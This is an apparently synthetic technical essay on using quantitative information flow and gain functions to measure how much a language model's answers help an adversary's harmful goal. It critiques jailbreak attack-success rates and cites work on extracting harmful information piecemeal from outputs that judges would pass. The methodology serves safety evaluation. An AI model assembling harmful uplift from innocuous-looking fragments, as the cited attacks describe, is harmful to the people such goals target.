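# Measuring how far a language model's answers help a harmful goal, using quantitative information flow

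## How quantitative information flow measures a leak

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures how much an observer can learn about a hidden fact from a system's output. Researchers developed it for programs that handle passwords, cryptographic keys and databases. These programs often reveal something about the data they protect, and engineers need to know whether the leak is small enough to tolerate. Large language models pose a related problem, because a person with a harmful goal may learn something useful from a model's answer. The usual safety tests do not measure how much the answer helped.

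### What an attack success rate counts

Developers and outside researchers test a model's safeguards by red teaming, which means sending the model requests it ought to refuse, often in disguise, and checking its answers. They usually summarise the results as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the fraction of attacks that a judge marks as producing undesirable behaviour. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or a second language model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found the rate in 66 of them. Only five of the 76 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

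The measured success rate can depend heavily on the choice of judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attack methods against three models, using the same 50 requests each time. One method succeeded 96.0% of the time under a keyword check, which counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model scored the replies for how specific and convincing they were. The researchers read the 50 selected replies for one of the models themselves and found that 31 returned the request instead of answering it. The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance that at least one succeeds.

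A better judge would remove some of this noise but would still combine two questions that Wan and colleagues separate: whether the model did what the request asked, and whether its output could cause harm. Either can be true without the other. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then used existing attacks to break the refusals and graded the answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%, so an attack can overcome a refusal and still produce a wrong answer. Conversely, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, point out that an adversary can gather information for a harmful purpose from outputs that no judge would mark as forbidden.

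The attack success rate also doesn't depend on who is reading. A passage that supplies a beginner's missing step may contain nothing new for a specialist, but the attack counts as one success either way. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring "harmful capability uplift" instead, which is the advantage a determined user gains from a model over search engines, open documents and ordinary software. Its review found few such measurements. Quantitative information flow can express the same comparison mathematically, because each of its measures starts from what a particular adversary knew beforehand.

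### Secrets, channels and posteriors

Here, the adversary is the person or program that sees a system's output and uses it for a harmful goal. The secret x is the fact that the adversary needs but lacks. The prior π is the probability the adversary assigns to each possible value of the secret before seeing any output. A channel C is a table with one row for each possible secret and one column for each possible output. The entry C(x,y) is the probability that the system produces output y when the secret is x, so each row adds up to 1. The theory assumes that the adversary knows both the prior and the channel.

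Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give a small example with three secrets and four outputs in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*. We can think of the secrets as three procedures, exactly one of which works, and the outputs as four answers a system might give.

| Secret | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
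| x₃ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |

Suppose the adversary starts with no preference, so that each secret has a prior probability of 1/3. After seeing an output, the adversary revises these probabilities by Bayes' theorem, and the revised set is the posterior. For y₁ the calculation runs as follows. Multiply each entry in the column by the prior of its row, which gives 1/3, 0 and 1/6. These add up to 1/2, the overall probability of seeing y₁. Dividing each product by that total leaves 2/3, 0 and 1/3. The other columns go the same way:

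| Output | Probability of the output | Posterior of x₁ | Posterior of x₂ | Posterior of x₃ | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | x₁ |
| y₂ | 5/18 | 0 | 3/5 | 2/5 | x₂ |
| y₃ | 5/36 | 0 | 3/5 | 2/5 | x₂ |
| y₄ | 1/12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | x₂ |

Outputs y₂ and y₃ lead to the same posterior, so they give the adversary the same information, however their wording differs. Output y₄ leaves the adversary with no uncertainty about the secret, but it occurs with a probability of only 1/12.

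### Bayes vulnerability and min-entropy leakage

To turn these posteriors into a single number, one has to decide what the adversary wants. The simplest assumption is that the adversary gets one guess at the secret and gains only if the guess is exactly right. Bayes vulnerability is the probability that the best such guess succeeds. Before any output it is just the largest prior probability:

V(π) = the maximum over x of π(x)

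After the output, the adversary picks the most probable secret in whichever posterior has arisen, and the measure averages over the outputs that might occur:

V(π,C) = the sum over y of [the maximum over x of π(x)C(x,y)]

In the example, V(π) is 1/3. The largest products in the four columns are 1/3, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/12, so V(π,C) is their sum, 2/3. Seeing the output therefore doubles the adversary's chance of being right.

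Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of that factor, log₂(V(π,C)/V(π)). It is measured in bits, and a doubling of the chance of a correct guess is one bit. A leakage of zero means that the output did not improve that chance. The figure is an average, so it can hide differences between secrets. In the example, the adversary never guesses x₃, so when x₃ is the true secret, the guess is wrong with or without the output.

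If a different adversary already gives x₁ a probability of 3/4 and splits the rest equally between x₂ and x₃, the same table raises Bayes vulnerability from 3/4 to 7/8, a factor of 7/6, and the leakage drops to about 0.22 bits. The system behaves exactly as before, so an attack success rate would not reflect the change in adversary.

The chance of success with one guess is a useful measure even though real adversaries can try again, because m guesses multiply that chance by at most m. If an adversary can succeed in a few guesses, the chance of success with one guess can't be negligible.

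### Why Smith replaced Shannon's measure

Earlier work in the field used Shannon entropy instead. Introduced by Claude Shannon in 1948, it measures uncertainty about a value as the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible values, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and a uniformly random 32-bit number has 32. The leak is the entropy of the secret before the output is seen minus the expected entropy afterwards. Clark, Hunt and Malacaria measured leakage from program variables this way in *A static analysis for quantifying information flow in a simple imperative language*, and by the late 2000s others had applied the same definitions to anonymity protocols and to side channels, such as a program's running time.

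In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Geoffrey Smith, a computer scientist at Florida International University, accepted that Shannon leakage is zero exactly when the output is independent of the secret. But he objected that its other values do not track how dangerous a leak is, as they should, and wrote two short programs to show this. Lecture slides from Aarhus University, *Quantitative security* (2025), reproduce the central pages of his argument.

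Both programs hold a secret number of 8k bits, with every value equally likely. The first prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The second prints only the last k + 1 bits of the secret. Neither program uses randomness, so the Shannon leakage of each equals the entropy of its output. For the first program, the output 1 occurs 7/8 of the time and contributes 0.169 bits, while the many rare outputs that reveal the secret together contribute k bits. The first program therefore leaks k + 0.169 bits and the second leaks k + 1, so the second leaks slightly more by Shannon's measure.

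An adversary would see it otherwise. One time in eight the first program hands over the entire secret. The second always leaves 7k − 1 bits unknown, so a guess succeeds with probability 1/2^(7k−1). With k = 8, which makes the secret 64 bits long, the figures are these:

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of one correct guess after the output | just over 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ (about 36 million billion) |
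| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

We can calculate the last row by counting the different outputs each program can produce. When a program involves no randomness and all secrets are equally likely, its min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of that count. The first program can produce 2⁶¹ + 1 different outputs, and the second can produce 2⁹.

*Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021) attributes the discrepancy to Shannon entropy measuring the average case. That is right, but min-entropy leakage also averages over outputs. It averages the probability of a correct guess, whereas Shannon's measure averages the number of bits still unknown. In the first program, seven runs in eight reveal almost nothing, so the average number of unknown bits stays high even though the eighth run reveals the whole secret.

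Shannon entropy gives a lower bound on the expected number of guesses an adversary needs to find the secret. For the first program at k = 8, that bound is more than ten million billion guesses. The bound is correct, but it doesn't reveal that one adversary in eight succeeds on the first guess. Attempts to use Shannon entropy to bound the success of a single guess give poor results. The standard one, Fano's inequality, gives a lower bound on the probability that a guess fails, but this can be far below the real probability. For a program that reveals five bits of a 32-bit secret, the bound is about 81%, while the real probability of failure is above 99.999999%.

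Smith therefore started from the threat that an adversary will guess the secret. He defined vulnerability as the chance of guessing correctly in one try, and only then took a logarithm to express it in bits. This definition guarantees that if the min-entropy remaining after the output is h bits, the expected chance of a correct guess is exactly 2^(−h).

### From one guess to other goals

The same paper also showed a limit of the new measure. Smith compared the first program with a third, which always prints everything except the last three bits of the secret. The two have almost the same min-entropy leakage, but the first reveals the whole secret an eighth of the time and almost nothing otherwise, while the third always narrows it down to eight candidates. Which is worse depends on what the adversary can do with partial information. An adversary who can test all eight candidates will always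 find the secret from the third program's output.

In 2012 Smith and three colleagues answered this with g-leakage, which replaces the single exact guess with a gain function, a rule for what the adversary gains from each action under each possible secret. Min-entropy leakage is the special case in which a correct guess gains 1 and anything else gains 0. The 2014 article by Alvim and colleagues, the source of the three-row table above, added a way to measure leakage as a difference, alongside the ratio, and studied the largest leak a channel can cause when the prior is unknown. Alvim and five co-authors then gathered the theory into a textbook, *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow* (2020). Its chapter *On g-vulnerability* treats Bayes vulnerability as one basic threat among many.

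### When the secret is a fact about the world

In nearly all of this literature, the secret is something that belongs to somebody, such as a user's password, a patient's entry in a database or the key inside a chip, and the system holding it is supposed to protect it. Language models can also leak secrets of this kind. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) had models write stories while holding a secret word in their instructions. A guesser then picked which of two stories went with a given word, and was right up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. In Smith's terms, 79% accuracy means a leak of at least 0.66 bits, and more if a better guesser is possible. When the models were told to avoid anything associated with the word, the guesser's accuracy fell below 50% for most of them. Bayes vulnerability counts this as a leak too, because an adversary who knows that the models do this can pick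 the other story.

Suppose exactly one of eight harmful procedures works and the adversary has no idea which. The adversary learns from a model's answer which half of the list contains the working one, so Bayes vulnerability rises from 1/8 to 1/4 and the min-entropy leakage is one bit. The arithmetic is the same as for a password, but this secret is a fact about the world that nobody entrusted to the model and that may well be in print. If the adversary could have narrowed the list to the same four procedures with an afternoon of searching, the prior should reflect that, and the answer then leaks nothing.

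A language model is also meant to inform its users, whereas a password checker should reveal as little as possible about the password. The closest system in the older literature is the statistical database, which, as Alvim and colleagues note, must by design reveal information derived from entries that should themselves stay confidential. A model that had to leak nothing about any fact someone might misuse could say little about chemistry or computer security. An engineer can also run a password checker on every possible password and fill in the channel row by row, but nobody can observe how a model would answer if a different procedure worked.

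Whether quantitative information flow can measure how much a model's answer helps a given adversary with a harmful goal depends on how many of the theory's inputs an analyst can supply. The analyst has to express the goal as a secret and a gain function, and describe what the adversary already knows or could work out alone. The analyst then chooses whether to score a single answer or the whole model, and whether to use a ratio or a difference. If the goal or the adversary is uncertain, the theory provides upper bounds. Estimates for a real model have to come from samples of its output, or from tests in which a second language model plays the adversary, and they have to account for an adversary who asks many questions. Finally, the analyst compares the results with trials involving human participants and with the risk thresholds that developers use.

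## Describing the harmful goal as a secret and a gain function

To measure how far an answer helps a harmful goal, an analyst must first restate the goal as a secret x, with a complete list of the values it might take, and a gain function. The gain function specifies what the adversary gains by acting on a belief about x, whether that belief is right or wrong.

The list needs care even in a simple case. In the eight-procedure example, exactly one procedure works, so x has eight possible values. If exactly two work, x is the pair of working procedures and has 28 possible values, and a randomly chosen procedure works with probability 1/4 instead of 1/8. If there may be no working procedure, the list must also include "none", or the calculation will overstate every adversary's chances.

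### Actions and gains

A gain function g(w,x) states what the adversary gains from action w when the secret is x. The action need not be a guess at the whole secret. As Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019), in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, point out, the adversary may want only a piece of the secret, a value close to it or one of its properties, so the theory allows any set of actions, even an infinite one. The g-vulnerability is the expected gain from the best action. Before any output it is

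V_g(π) = the maximum over w of [the sum over x of π(x)g(w,x)]

and after the output it is

V_g(π,C) = the sum over y of [the maximum over w of the sum over x of π(x)C(x,y)g(w,x)]

In the second formula, the maximum is inside the sum over outputs because the adversary can choose a different action for each output. The adversary can also ignore the output and take the action that was best beforehand, so V_g(π,C) is never smaller than V_g(π). Additive g-leakage is the difference between the two, and multiplicative g-leakage is the logarithm of their ratio. For a single exact guess, both formulas reduce to Bayes vulnerability.

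Gains can be negative, which lets the analyst represent the loss from a failed attempt. Alvim and colleagues require that the expected gain from the best action never be negative or infinite, whatever the prior. A vulnerability of zero then means no threat. Including a "do nothing" action with a gain of zero is enough to keep the vulnerability from falling below zero.

### Standard gain functions and the goals they suit

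A few gain functions cover many goals. Gaboardi and Stoughton list most of the ones below in *Quantitative Information Flow*, for students on a security course at Boston University.

| Type | Actions | Gain | A harmful goal it would suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact guess | Name one value | 1 if right, otherwise 0 | A single attempt at a task that only one method will accomplish |
| k tries | Name any k values | 1 if the secret is among them, otherwise 0 | A task the adversary can attempt k times |
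| Approximate knowledge | Name one value | 1 if right, less the further away it is | Finding a setting that has to be only roughly correct |
| Property | Name one class of values | 1 if the secret belongs to it, otherwise 0 | Learning which kind of equipment to buy, or whether a target has any protection |
| Penalty | Name one value, or abstain | 1 if right, −1 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | An attempt that would expose the adversary if it failed |

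In the rows for both k tries and a property, the adversary wins if the secret lies in the named set. The rows differ only in which sets the adversary may name. An adversary who could name any set could always win by naming the whole list, so the analyst has to choose the permitted actions as carefully as the gains. The k-tries function also assumes that the adversary can tell when an attempt has worked. Someone who gets no feedback, or gets it only after months, is closer to the exact-guess case.

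The 2012 article in which Smith and three colleagues introduced g-leakage includes an example of how much the choice of gain function matters. A database holds the passwords of 1,000 users, each 10 bits long, with all 1,024 possibilities equally likely. The system picks one user at random and reveals that user's name and password. If the adversary's goal is to guess the entire database, 10,000 bits are unknown beforehand and 9,990 afterwards, so the leak of 10 bits looks negligible. If instead any one user's password will do, the adversary's best guess beforehand succeeds with probability 1/1,024, which is 10 bits short of certainty. Afterwards the adversary is certain to succeed, so the system has leaked all 10 bits.

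If the system instead reveals the first bit of each of ten users' passwords, an adversary who wants the whole database still learns 10 bits. But an adversary who wants any one password still has nine bits to guess, so the chance of success rises only from 1/1,024 to 1/512, a leak of one bit. Under exact guessing, the two systems are equally bad, although only the first gives the adversary a complete password.

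### The eight procedures under different goals

Suppose the adversary in the eight-procedure example is a novice with no initial preference, and the model's answer correctly names the half of the list that contains the working procedure, either 1 to 4 or 5 to 8. How much the answer helps depends on the gain function:

| What the novice gains from | g-vulnerability before | g-vulnerability after |
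|---|---|---|
| Naming the right procedure in one guess | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Including it among four tries | 1/2 | 1 |
| Including it among eight tries | 1 | 1 |
| Naming it or one of its neighbours on the list | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Knowing whether its number is odd or even | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| +1 for success, −1 for failure, 0 for abstaining | 0 | 0 |

The answer guarantees success for a novice with four tries, but a novice with eight would have succeeded without it. If the odd-numbered procedures need one kind of equipment and the even-numbered ones another, the answer doesn't help the novice decide which kind to buy.

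In the last row, an attempt before seeing the answer has an expected gain of 1/8 − 7/8 = −3/4, so the novice does better to abstain and gain 0. The answer raises the expected gain of an attempt to 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, but abstaining is still better. The answer therefore adds nothing to the novice's expected gain, even though its min-entropy leakage is one bit.

A penalty does not always cancel a leak, though. In the earlier example with three procedures and four outputs, an adversary with no initial preference and the same penalty would also abstain before seeing an output. But after y₁, the best guess is right with probability 2/3, for an expected gain of 1/3. The expected gain is 1/5 after y₂ or y₃, and 1 after y₄. The average of these gains, weighted by the probabilities of the outputs, is 1/3, up from 0 without the system.

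The result for the novice also depends on the size of the penalty. If success gains 1 and failure loses c, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above c/(1 + c). For the novice, this means c must be below 1/7 before the answer and below 1/3 after it. With a penalty of 1/5, the novice would therefore make an attempt only after seeing the answer. An analyst who sets the penalty at 1 will report that the same answer is harmless, so the chosen value needs a justification.

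### Additive g-leakage as the value of information

Statisticians and economists defined the same quantity well before computer scientists did. In decision theory, a decision-maker chooses an action whose payoff depends on an unknown state of the world. The decision-maker may first see a signal related to the state. *The Value of a Stochastic Information Structure* (Azrieli and Lehrer, 2004) defines the value of a source of signals as the highest expected payoff the decision-maker can obtain by using it. This value is posterior g-vulnerability, with the state as the secret, the signal as the output and the payoff as the gain. Subtracting the best expected payoff without the signal gives what decision theorists call the expected value of information, which is additive g-leakage.

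Working from the security side, Boreale and Pampaloni (2015) defined leakage as the average fall in an adversary's uncertainty in *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*. They showed that their measures of uncertainty correspond to the expected loss of someone making the best possible forecast. After publishing a first version, they learned from a statistician about a large existing literature on the subject, including a 1962 article by Morris DeGroot with a model very close to their own.

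Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, also calculate the value of each piece of news separately. They use the decision-maker's updated beliefs to find the difference in expected payoff between the action that is best now and the one that was best before the news. When we average over all the outputs a system might give, the expected payoff of the first action becomes V_g(π,C). That of the second becomes V_g(π), because the adversary's posteriors average back to the prior. The average value of the news is therefore additive g-leakage again.

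Splitting up the calculation this way shows why some answers have no value. News is valuable only if it changes what the decision-maker does. Frankel and Kamenica give the example of a choice between two actions, where the better one depends on whether the probability of some state is above 0.5. News that moves the probability from 0.49 to 0.9 is valuable because it changes the choice, but news that moves it from 0.51 to 0.9 has no value, even though it changes the belief almost as much.

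The size of a change in belief is an unreliable guide to how much an answer helps. Frankel and Kamenica prove that no distance between beliefs that is a metric equals the value of information in any decision problem. This rules out the Euclidean distance between prior and posterior, but the square of that distance does correspond to a decision problem. Anyone who scores a model's answers by how far they shift a reader's beliefs therefore needs to check that some adversary would gain in proportion to the score.

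Without testing any model, the analyst can calculate an upper limit on the value of any answer about which procedure works. This limit is decision theory's expected value of perfect information, which is the increase in expected gain from learning the secret outright. For the novice with one guess, it is 1 − 1/8 = 7/8. The answer that names the right half is worth 1/8, a seventh of the maximum. For the novice with the penalty, perfect information is worth 1 and the answer that names the right half is worth 0.

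Suppose the novice gets two more answers, each of which halves the remaining candidates. The second answer leaves two procedures, and attempting one of them has an expected gain of zero, so the novice still has no reason to act. The third identifies the working procedure and is worth 1. Each of the three answers leaks one bit of min-entropy, but only the third adds any value. Radner and Stiglitz described this pattern in economics in 1984, showing that under certain conditions the first small amount of information is worth nothing. Chade and Schlee (2000) explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that, unless the information is useless, its value must then grow at an increasing rate over some range.

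Whitmeyer (2024) shows in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that that conclusion depends on how we measure the amount of information. For example, instead of giving the three partial answers, a model might reveal the working procedure with some probability and otherwise reveal nothing. If we measure information by that probability, its value to the novice rises in a straight line from the start. So a tester who finds that one partial answer is worth nothing cannot assume that a few more like it would also be worthless.

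### Choosing a measure means choosing a goal

A ready-made measure of vulnerability still carries an assumption about the adversary's goal, whether or not the analyst writes it down, if the measure meets two weak conditions, continuity and convexity. Alvim and colleagues prove that any such measure is a g-vulnerability for some gain function. Continuity means that a tiny change in the prior never causes a jump in the measure. Convexity means that an adversary who doesn't know which of two priors applies is, on average, no better off than one who does.

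Shannon entropy is an example if we use losses instead of gains. The adversary's action is a forecast that assigns a probability to every possible secret, and the loss is −log₂ of the probability assigned to the true one. The best forecast is the adversary's actual belief, and its expected loss is the Shannon entropy. Few people with a harmful goal are trying to minimise this kind of loss, which is Smith's objection to the measure in other terms.

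### Goals with several parts

Most serious goals require more than one fact. In *When Not All Bits Are Equal*, Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider divide the secret into fields, such as a name, an address or a key, and assign a worth to every combination of fields. The worth can't be negative, and a larger combination can't be worth less than any part of it. But two fields may be worth far more together than separately. Their example is an encrypted message and its key, each nearly worthless without the other.

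We can use the same idea to describe a goal with a bottleneck. Suppose an adversary needs two facts, each with four equally likely values, and gains 1 only by getting both right. The chance of success beforehand is 1/16. An answer that supplies the first fact raises it to 1/4, a gain of 3/16. If the adversary already knew the second fact, the same answer would raise the chance from 1/4 to 1, a gain of 3/4. The answer is worth four times as much in this case because it supplies the only missing fact.

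Long procedures make the difference larger. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the adversary gets nine of them right with probability 0.9 each and the tenth with probability 0.05. If the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds about 1.9% of the time. An answer that makes one of the nine easier steps certain raises this to about 2.2%, while an answer that makes the hard step certain raises it to 38.7%. A judge who grades answers by detail or specificity might prefer the first. To see the difference, the analyst must estimate the adversary's chances at every step, and the estimate for the hardest step matters most.

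The analyst also cannot write out the gain function for a long procedure entry by entry. A procedure of ten steps with four options each has just over a million possible secrets and as many possible plans, which makes more than a trillion pairs. The analyst has to use a general rule instead, for example that a plan succeeds only if every step is right. That rule is usually too strict, because some mistakes are harmless and others can be corrected, and each exception requires a further judgement about the task.

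### Skill and effort

An adversary may know which procedure works and still be unable to carry it out. A gain function can partly represent this if the analyst replaces the gain of 1 for the right procedure with the probability that this adversary would complete it successfully. If that probability is 1/10, the model's answer raises the novice's chance of success with one guess from 1/80 to 1/40. The chance still doubles, but the absolute increase is a tenth of what it was with a gain of 1.

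The theory keeps the gain function fixed and lets the output change only the adversary's beliefs, but a good explanation may also make its reader more competent. If the answer halves the number of candidates and also raises the probability of completing the right procedure from 1/10 to 3/10, the chance of success rises sixfold, from 1/80 to 3/40, while the formula gives a factor of two.

The analyst can sometimes fix this by treating the missing technique as another part of the secret, with its own list of possible values. This works for know-how that can be stated as a choice between alternatives, but not for skills that come only with practice. Finding out how far a model's help can substitute for practice requires trials with people.

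A similar problem is that the theory ignores the effort needed to work out a secret from an output. It assumes that the adversary has unlimited computing power and immediately draws every conclusion that the output permits. The textbook pages that Gaboardi and Stoughton reproduce illustrate this with a secret 1,000-bit prime p. If a system outputs p², anyone can recover p by taking a square root. If it outputs p multiplied by another large prime, recovering p requires factoring the product, which is difficult for ordinary computers. Both outputs leave only one possible value of p, so the two leaks are equal under the theory.

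The theory assumes that the adversary has unlimited time and computing power, so it leaves out much of the help from language models that one would like to measure. A model can help an adversary by doing a calculation, or by finding the one relevant paragraph in a long public manual. If the adversary already has the data or the manual, the theory gives this help no value, because the assumed adversary could do the same work without the model.

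Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider offer a partial remedy. They suggest that if an adversary can work out A from B, then B should be worth at least as much as A divided by the work required. By this rule, a public encryption key is worth very little, although in principle it determines the private key. The analyst could likewise assign little worth to the data behind a difficult calculation and much more to the result. But someone still has to estimate the work required, and that is harder for a human reader than counting the steps of a computation.

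### Cautious adversaries

The penalty for failure is one way to describe an adversary who avoids risk. Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider describe an extreme case, an adversary who acts only when certain. For this adversary, partial answers about the eight procedures have no value until only one candidate is left. They note that g-leakage cannot express such a goal exactly, because the value jumps from zero to its maximum at that point. A large penalty comes close, however. If a failure loses 99 times what a success gains, the adversary will act only when the probability of success is above 99%.

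*An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (Zarrabian and Sadeghi, 2024) replaces the ordinary average of the adversary's possible gains with a Kolmogorov–Nagumo mean. To calculate it, one applies a chosen function to every gain, averages the results and then applies the function's inverse. With a logarithm, this gives the geometric mean, which gives more weight to low gains. For example, if gains of 0.9 and 0.1 are equally likely, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3.

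*A Generalized Leakage Interpretation of Alpha-Mutual Information* (Kamatsuka and Yoshida, 2026) uses a gain function to connect a family of measures from information theory. The adversary divides a total probability of 1 among the possible secrets and gains the share placed on the true one. A parameter α sets the adversary's attitude to risk. At α = 1, the adversary is cautious and the measure is Shannon mutual information. As α grows without limit, the adversary becomes indifferent to risk and the measure becomes min-entropy leakage.

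Of Smith's two programs, an adversary with α = 1 would prefer the one that always reveals the last few bits, so Shannon's measure ranks the programs correctly for that adversary. But an adversary who loses nothing by guessing wrong has no reason to share this cautious preference.

For a harmful goal, an explicit penalty is usually the better choice. An analyst can ask people who know the field how much money and time a failed attempt would waste and how much risk of arrest it would carry, but it is unclear what evidence would determine the value of α. Also, when an attempt can only succeed or fail and the chosen function gives failure a finite value, changing the average changes only the reported figure. The best action is still the one most likely to succeed.

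### Whose gains, and how severe the harm

Critics of the framework most often question the choice of gain function. Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider acknowledge this and propose a procedure that starts from three inputs: what the adversary knows from other sources, which pieces of information the defender considers sensitive in themselves, and the consistency rules that the numbers must satisfy. The procedure makes the judgements explicit, but somebody still has to supply the values for the second input.

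In a gain function, worth can mean either the adversary's benefit or the damage to the victim. The two may be close for a stolen password, but they can differ greatly for other harmful goals. For example, a thief who takes a small sum may also disable a hospital. The distinction affects the calculation because the adversary chooses an action based on their own benefit, while a developer or regulator wants to know the expected damage.

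Using the damage as the gain, as if the adversary wanted to do as much harm as possible, can understate how much an answer increases the expected damage. It gives an upper limit on the expected damage after the answer, for any adversary with the same beliefs and available actions, but not on the increase. For example, the novice whose gain from a failed attempt is −1/5 makes no attempt without the answer and succeeds a quarter of the time with it. If a success does one unit of damage, the answer raises the expected damage from 0 to 1/4. An adversary who only wanted to cause damage would have tried even without the answer, so the expected damage would rise from 1/8 to 1/4, which is half the increase for the novice.

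A sounder method uses one function for the adversary's gain and another for the damage. The analyst uses the gain function to find the adversary's best action before and after the adversary sees the output, then calculates the expected damage from each action. The leak measured in damage is no longer guaranteed to be non-negative. For example, an answer that directs an adversary to an easier but less destructive target would increase the adversary's gain but reduce the expected damage.

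If every success is equally severe, the analyst can account for severity at the end of the calculation. Multiplying all the gains by a constant multiplies both vulnerabilities by it, so a harm that is a thousand times as severe gives a thousand times the additive leakage. The ratio stays the same, which is one reason the choice between a ratio and a difference matters. If some actions would do much more damage than others, the analyst has to enter a severity for each pair of action and secret.

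### What to write down before measuring

All of these choices can be made before anyone looks at a model's output, and they should be. The answer about the eight procedures doubles the novice's expected gain under one reasonable gain function and adds nothing under another, so an evaluator who chose afterwards could obtain almost any result. For the novice with the penalty, the written description might look like this:

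| Item | Entry for the eight-procedure example |
|---|---|
| Possible secrets | Procedures 1 to 8, exactly one of which works |
| Available actions | Attempt one named procedure, or do nothing |
| Number of attempts | One |
| Adversary's gains | +1 for success, −1 for failure, 0 for doing nothing |
| Damage | One unit for a success, none otherwise |
| Skill | The novice can carry out any of the eight correctly |
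| Effort | The novice can draw any conclusion the answer permits, at no cost |
| Averaging | Ordinary expected value |

The entries for skill and the penalty for failure are the most open to dispute, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation with other plausible values for them. For example, if the penalty for failure is 1/5 instead of 1, the g-vulnerability after the answer is 1/10 instead of 0.

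## Setting what the adversary already knows and can work out

The written description of the goal does not yet include the prior, which is the adversary's starting beliefs. Changing the prior can change the result as much as changing the answer would.

### A novice and an expert read the same answer

So far, the reader of the answer about the eight procedures has been a novice with no initial preference. Suppose an expert reads it too. The expert assigns a probability of 1/2 to procedure 1 being the one that works and 1/14 to each of the other seven. As before, the answer correctly names the half of the list that contains the working procedure.

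The expert expects the answer "1 to 4" with probability 1/2 + 3/14 = 5/7, and "5 to 8" with probability 2/7. After "1 to 4", the probability of procedure 1 rises to (1/2)/(5/7) = 7/10. After "5 to 8", procedure 1 is ruled out and each of the last four has a probability of 1/4. With one guess, the expert's chance of success after the answer is

5/7 × 7/10 + 2/7 × 1/4 = 1/2 + 1/14 = 4/7

Without the answer, the expert's chance was 1/2, so the expert gains 1/14, or about 0.071. The novice's chance rises from 1/8 to 1/4, a gain of 0.125. All of the expert's gain comes from the less likely answer, "5 to 8". The answer "1 to 4" makes the expert more confident in procedure 1, but the expert would have chosen it anyway.

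If a failure loses as much as a success gains, the order changes. Before the answer, the expert's expected gain from trying procedure 1 is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, no better than abstaining. After "1 to 4" it is 7/10 − 3/10 = 2/5. After "5 to 8" the expert abstains, because any attempt would have an expected gain of −1/2. The answer therefore raises the expert's expected gain by 5/7 × 2/5 = 2/7, or about 0.286, and does not raise the novice's.

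A third reader has narrowed the list to procedures 1 and 5 and can't decide between them. For this person, either answer settles the matter. The table shows how much the answer raises each reader's expected gain when they can make one attempt and a success gains 1:

| Reader | Failure costs nothing | Failure costs 1/5 | Failure costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Expert | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.286 |
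| Reader with two candidates | 0.500 | 0.600 | 1 |

The novice and the expert gain equally from the answer when the penalty for failure is 5/23, or about 22%, of the reward for success. The answer helps the novice more when the penalty is smaller and the expert more when it is larger, until the penalty reaches 7/3 of the reward and the answer helps neither. An evaluator therefore can't say whether an answer mainly helps novices or experts without first stating the goal.

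These figures assume the expert's beliefs are well founded, but Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone point out that an attacker's side information may be inaccurate, misleading or outdated.

### Where the prior can come from

The uniform prior, which gives every possible secret the same probability, is the easiest to write down. It needs no data, and no other prior gives a larger min-entropy leakage. But it can be badly wrong about a particular adversary. Alvim and colleagues use the example of a cancer test that detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 7% of healthy people. If one person in 125 has cancer, the best guess is "no cancer" whatever the result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. Under a uniform prior, the same test would raise the chance of a correct guess from 0.5 to 0.915. A uniform prior also depends on how the analyst lists the possible secrets. Splitting procedure 8 into two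 variants lowers the probability of procedure 1 from 1/8 to 1/9, although the adversary has learned nothing.

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, note that many applications have a public source for the prior, such as a population density map when the secret is someone's location. No such source exists for what people believe about harmful procedures, but an analyst can ask specialists to estimate it. This may be the only option for an adversary whom researchers could not recruit, such as a well-funded group, and it avoids running a trial on a hazardous subject. Specialists can also point out links between facts that would let an answer on one subject reveal something about another. Their main difficulty is imagining not knowing what they know, so the analyst should question several separately and repeat the calculation with each estimate.

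A trial can measure the prior more directly by testing people who have only baseline access, meaning whatever the adversary could use without the tested model. The organisers have to decide what that includes. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the control group worked for eight weeks with search engines, public databases, preprint servers and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but could not post, send email or use messaging apps. The researchers also blocked all known language-model tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. Blocking these tools isolates the effect of language models, but many real adversaries have AI summaries and could ask an acquaintance for help.

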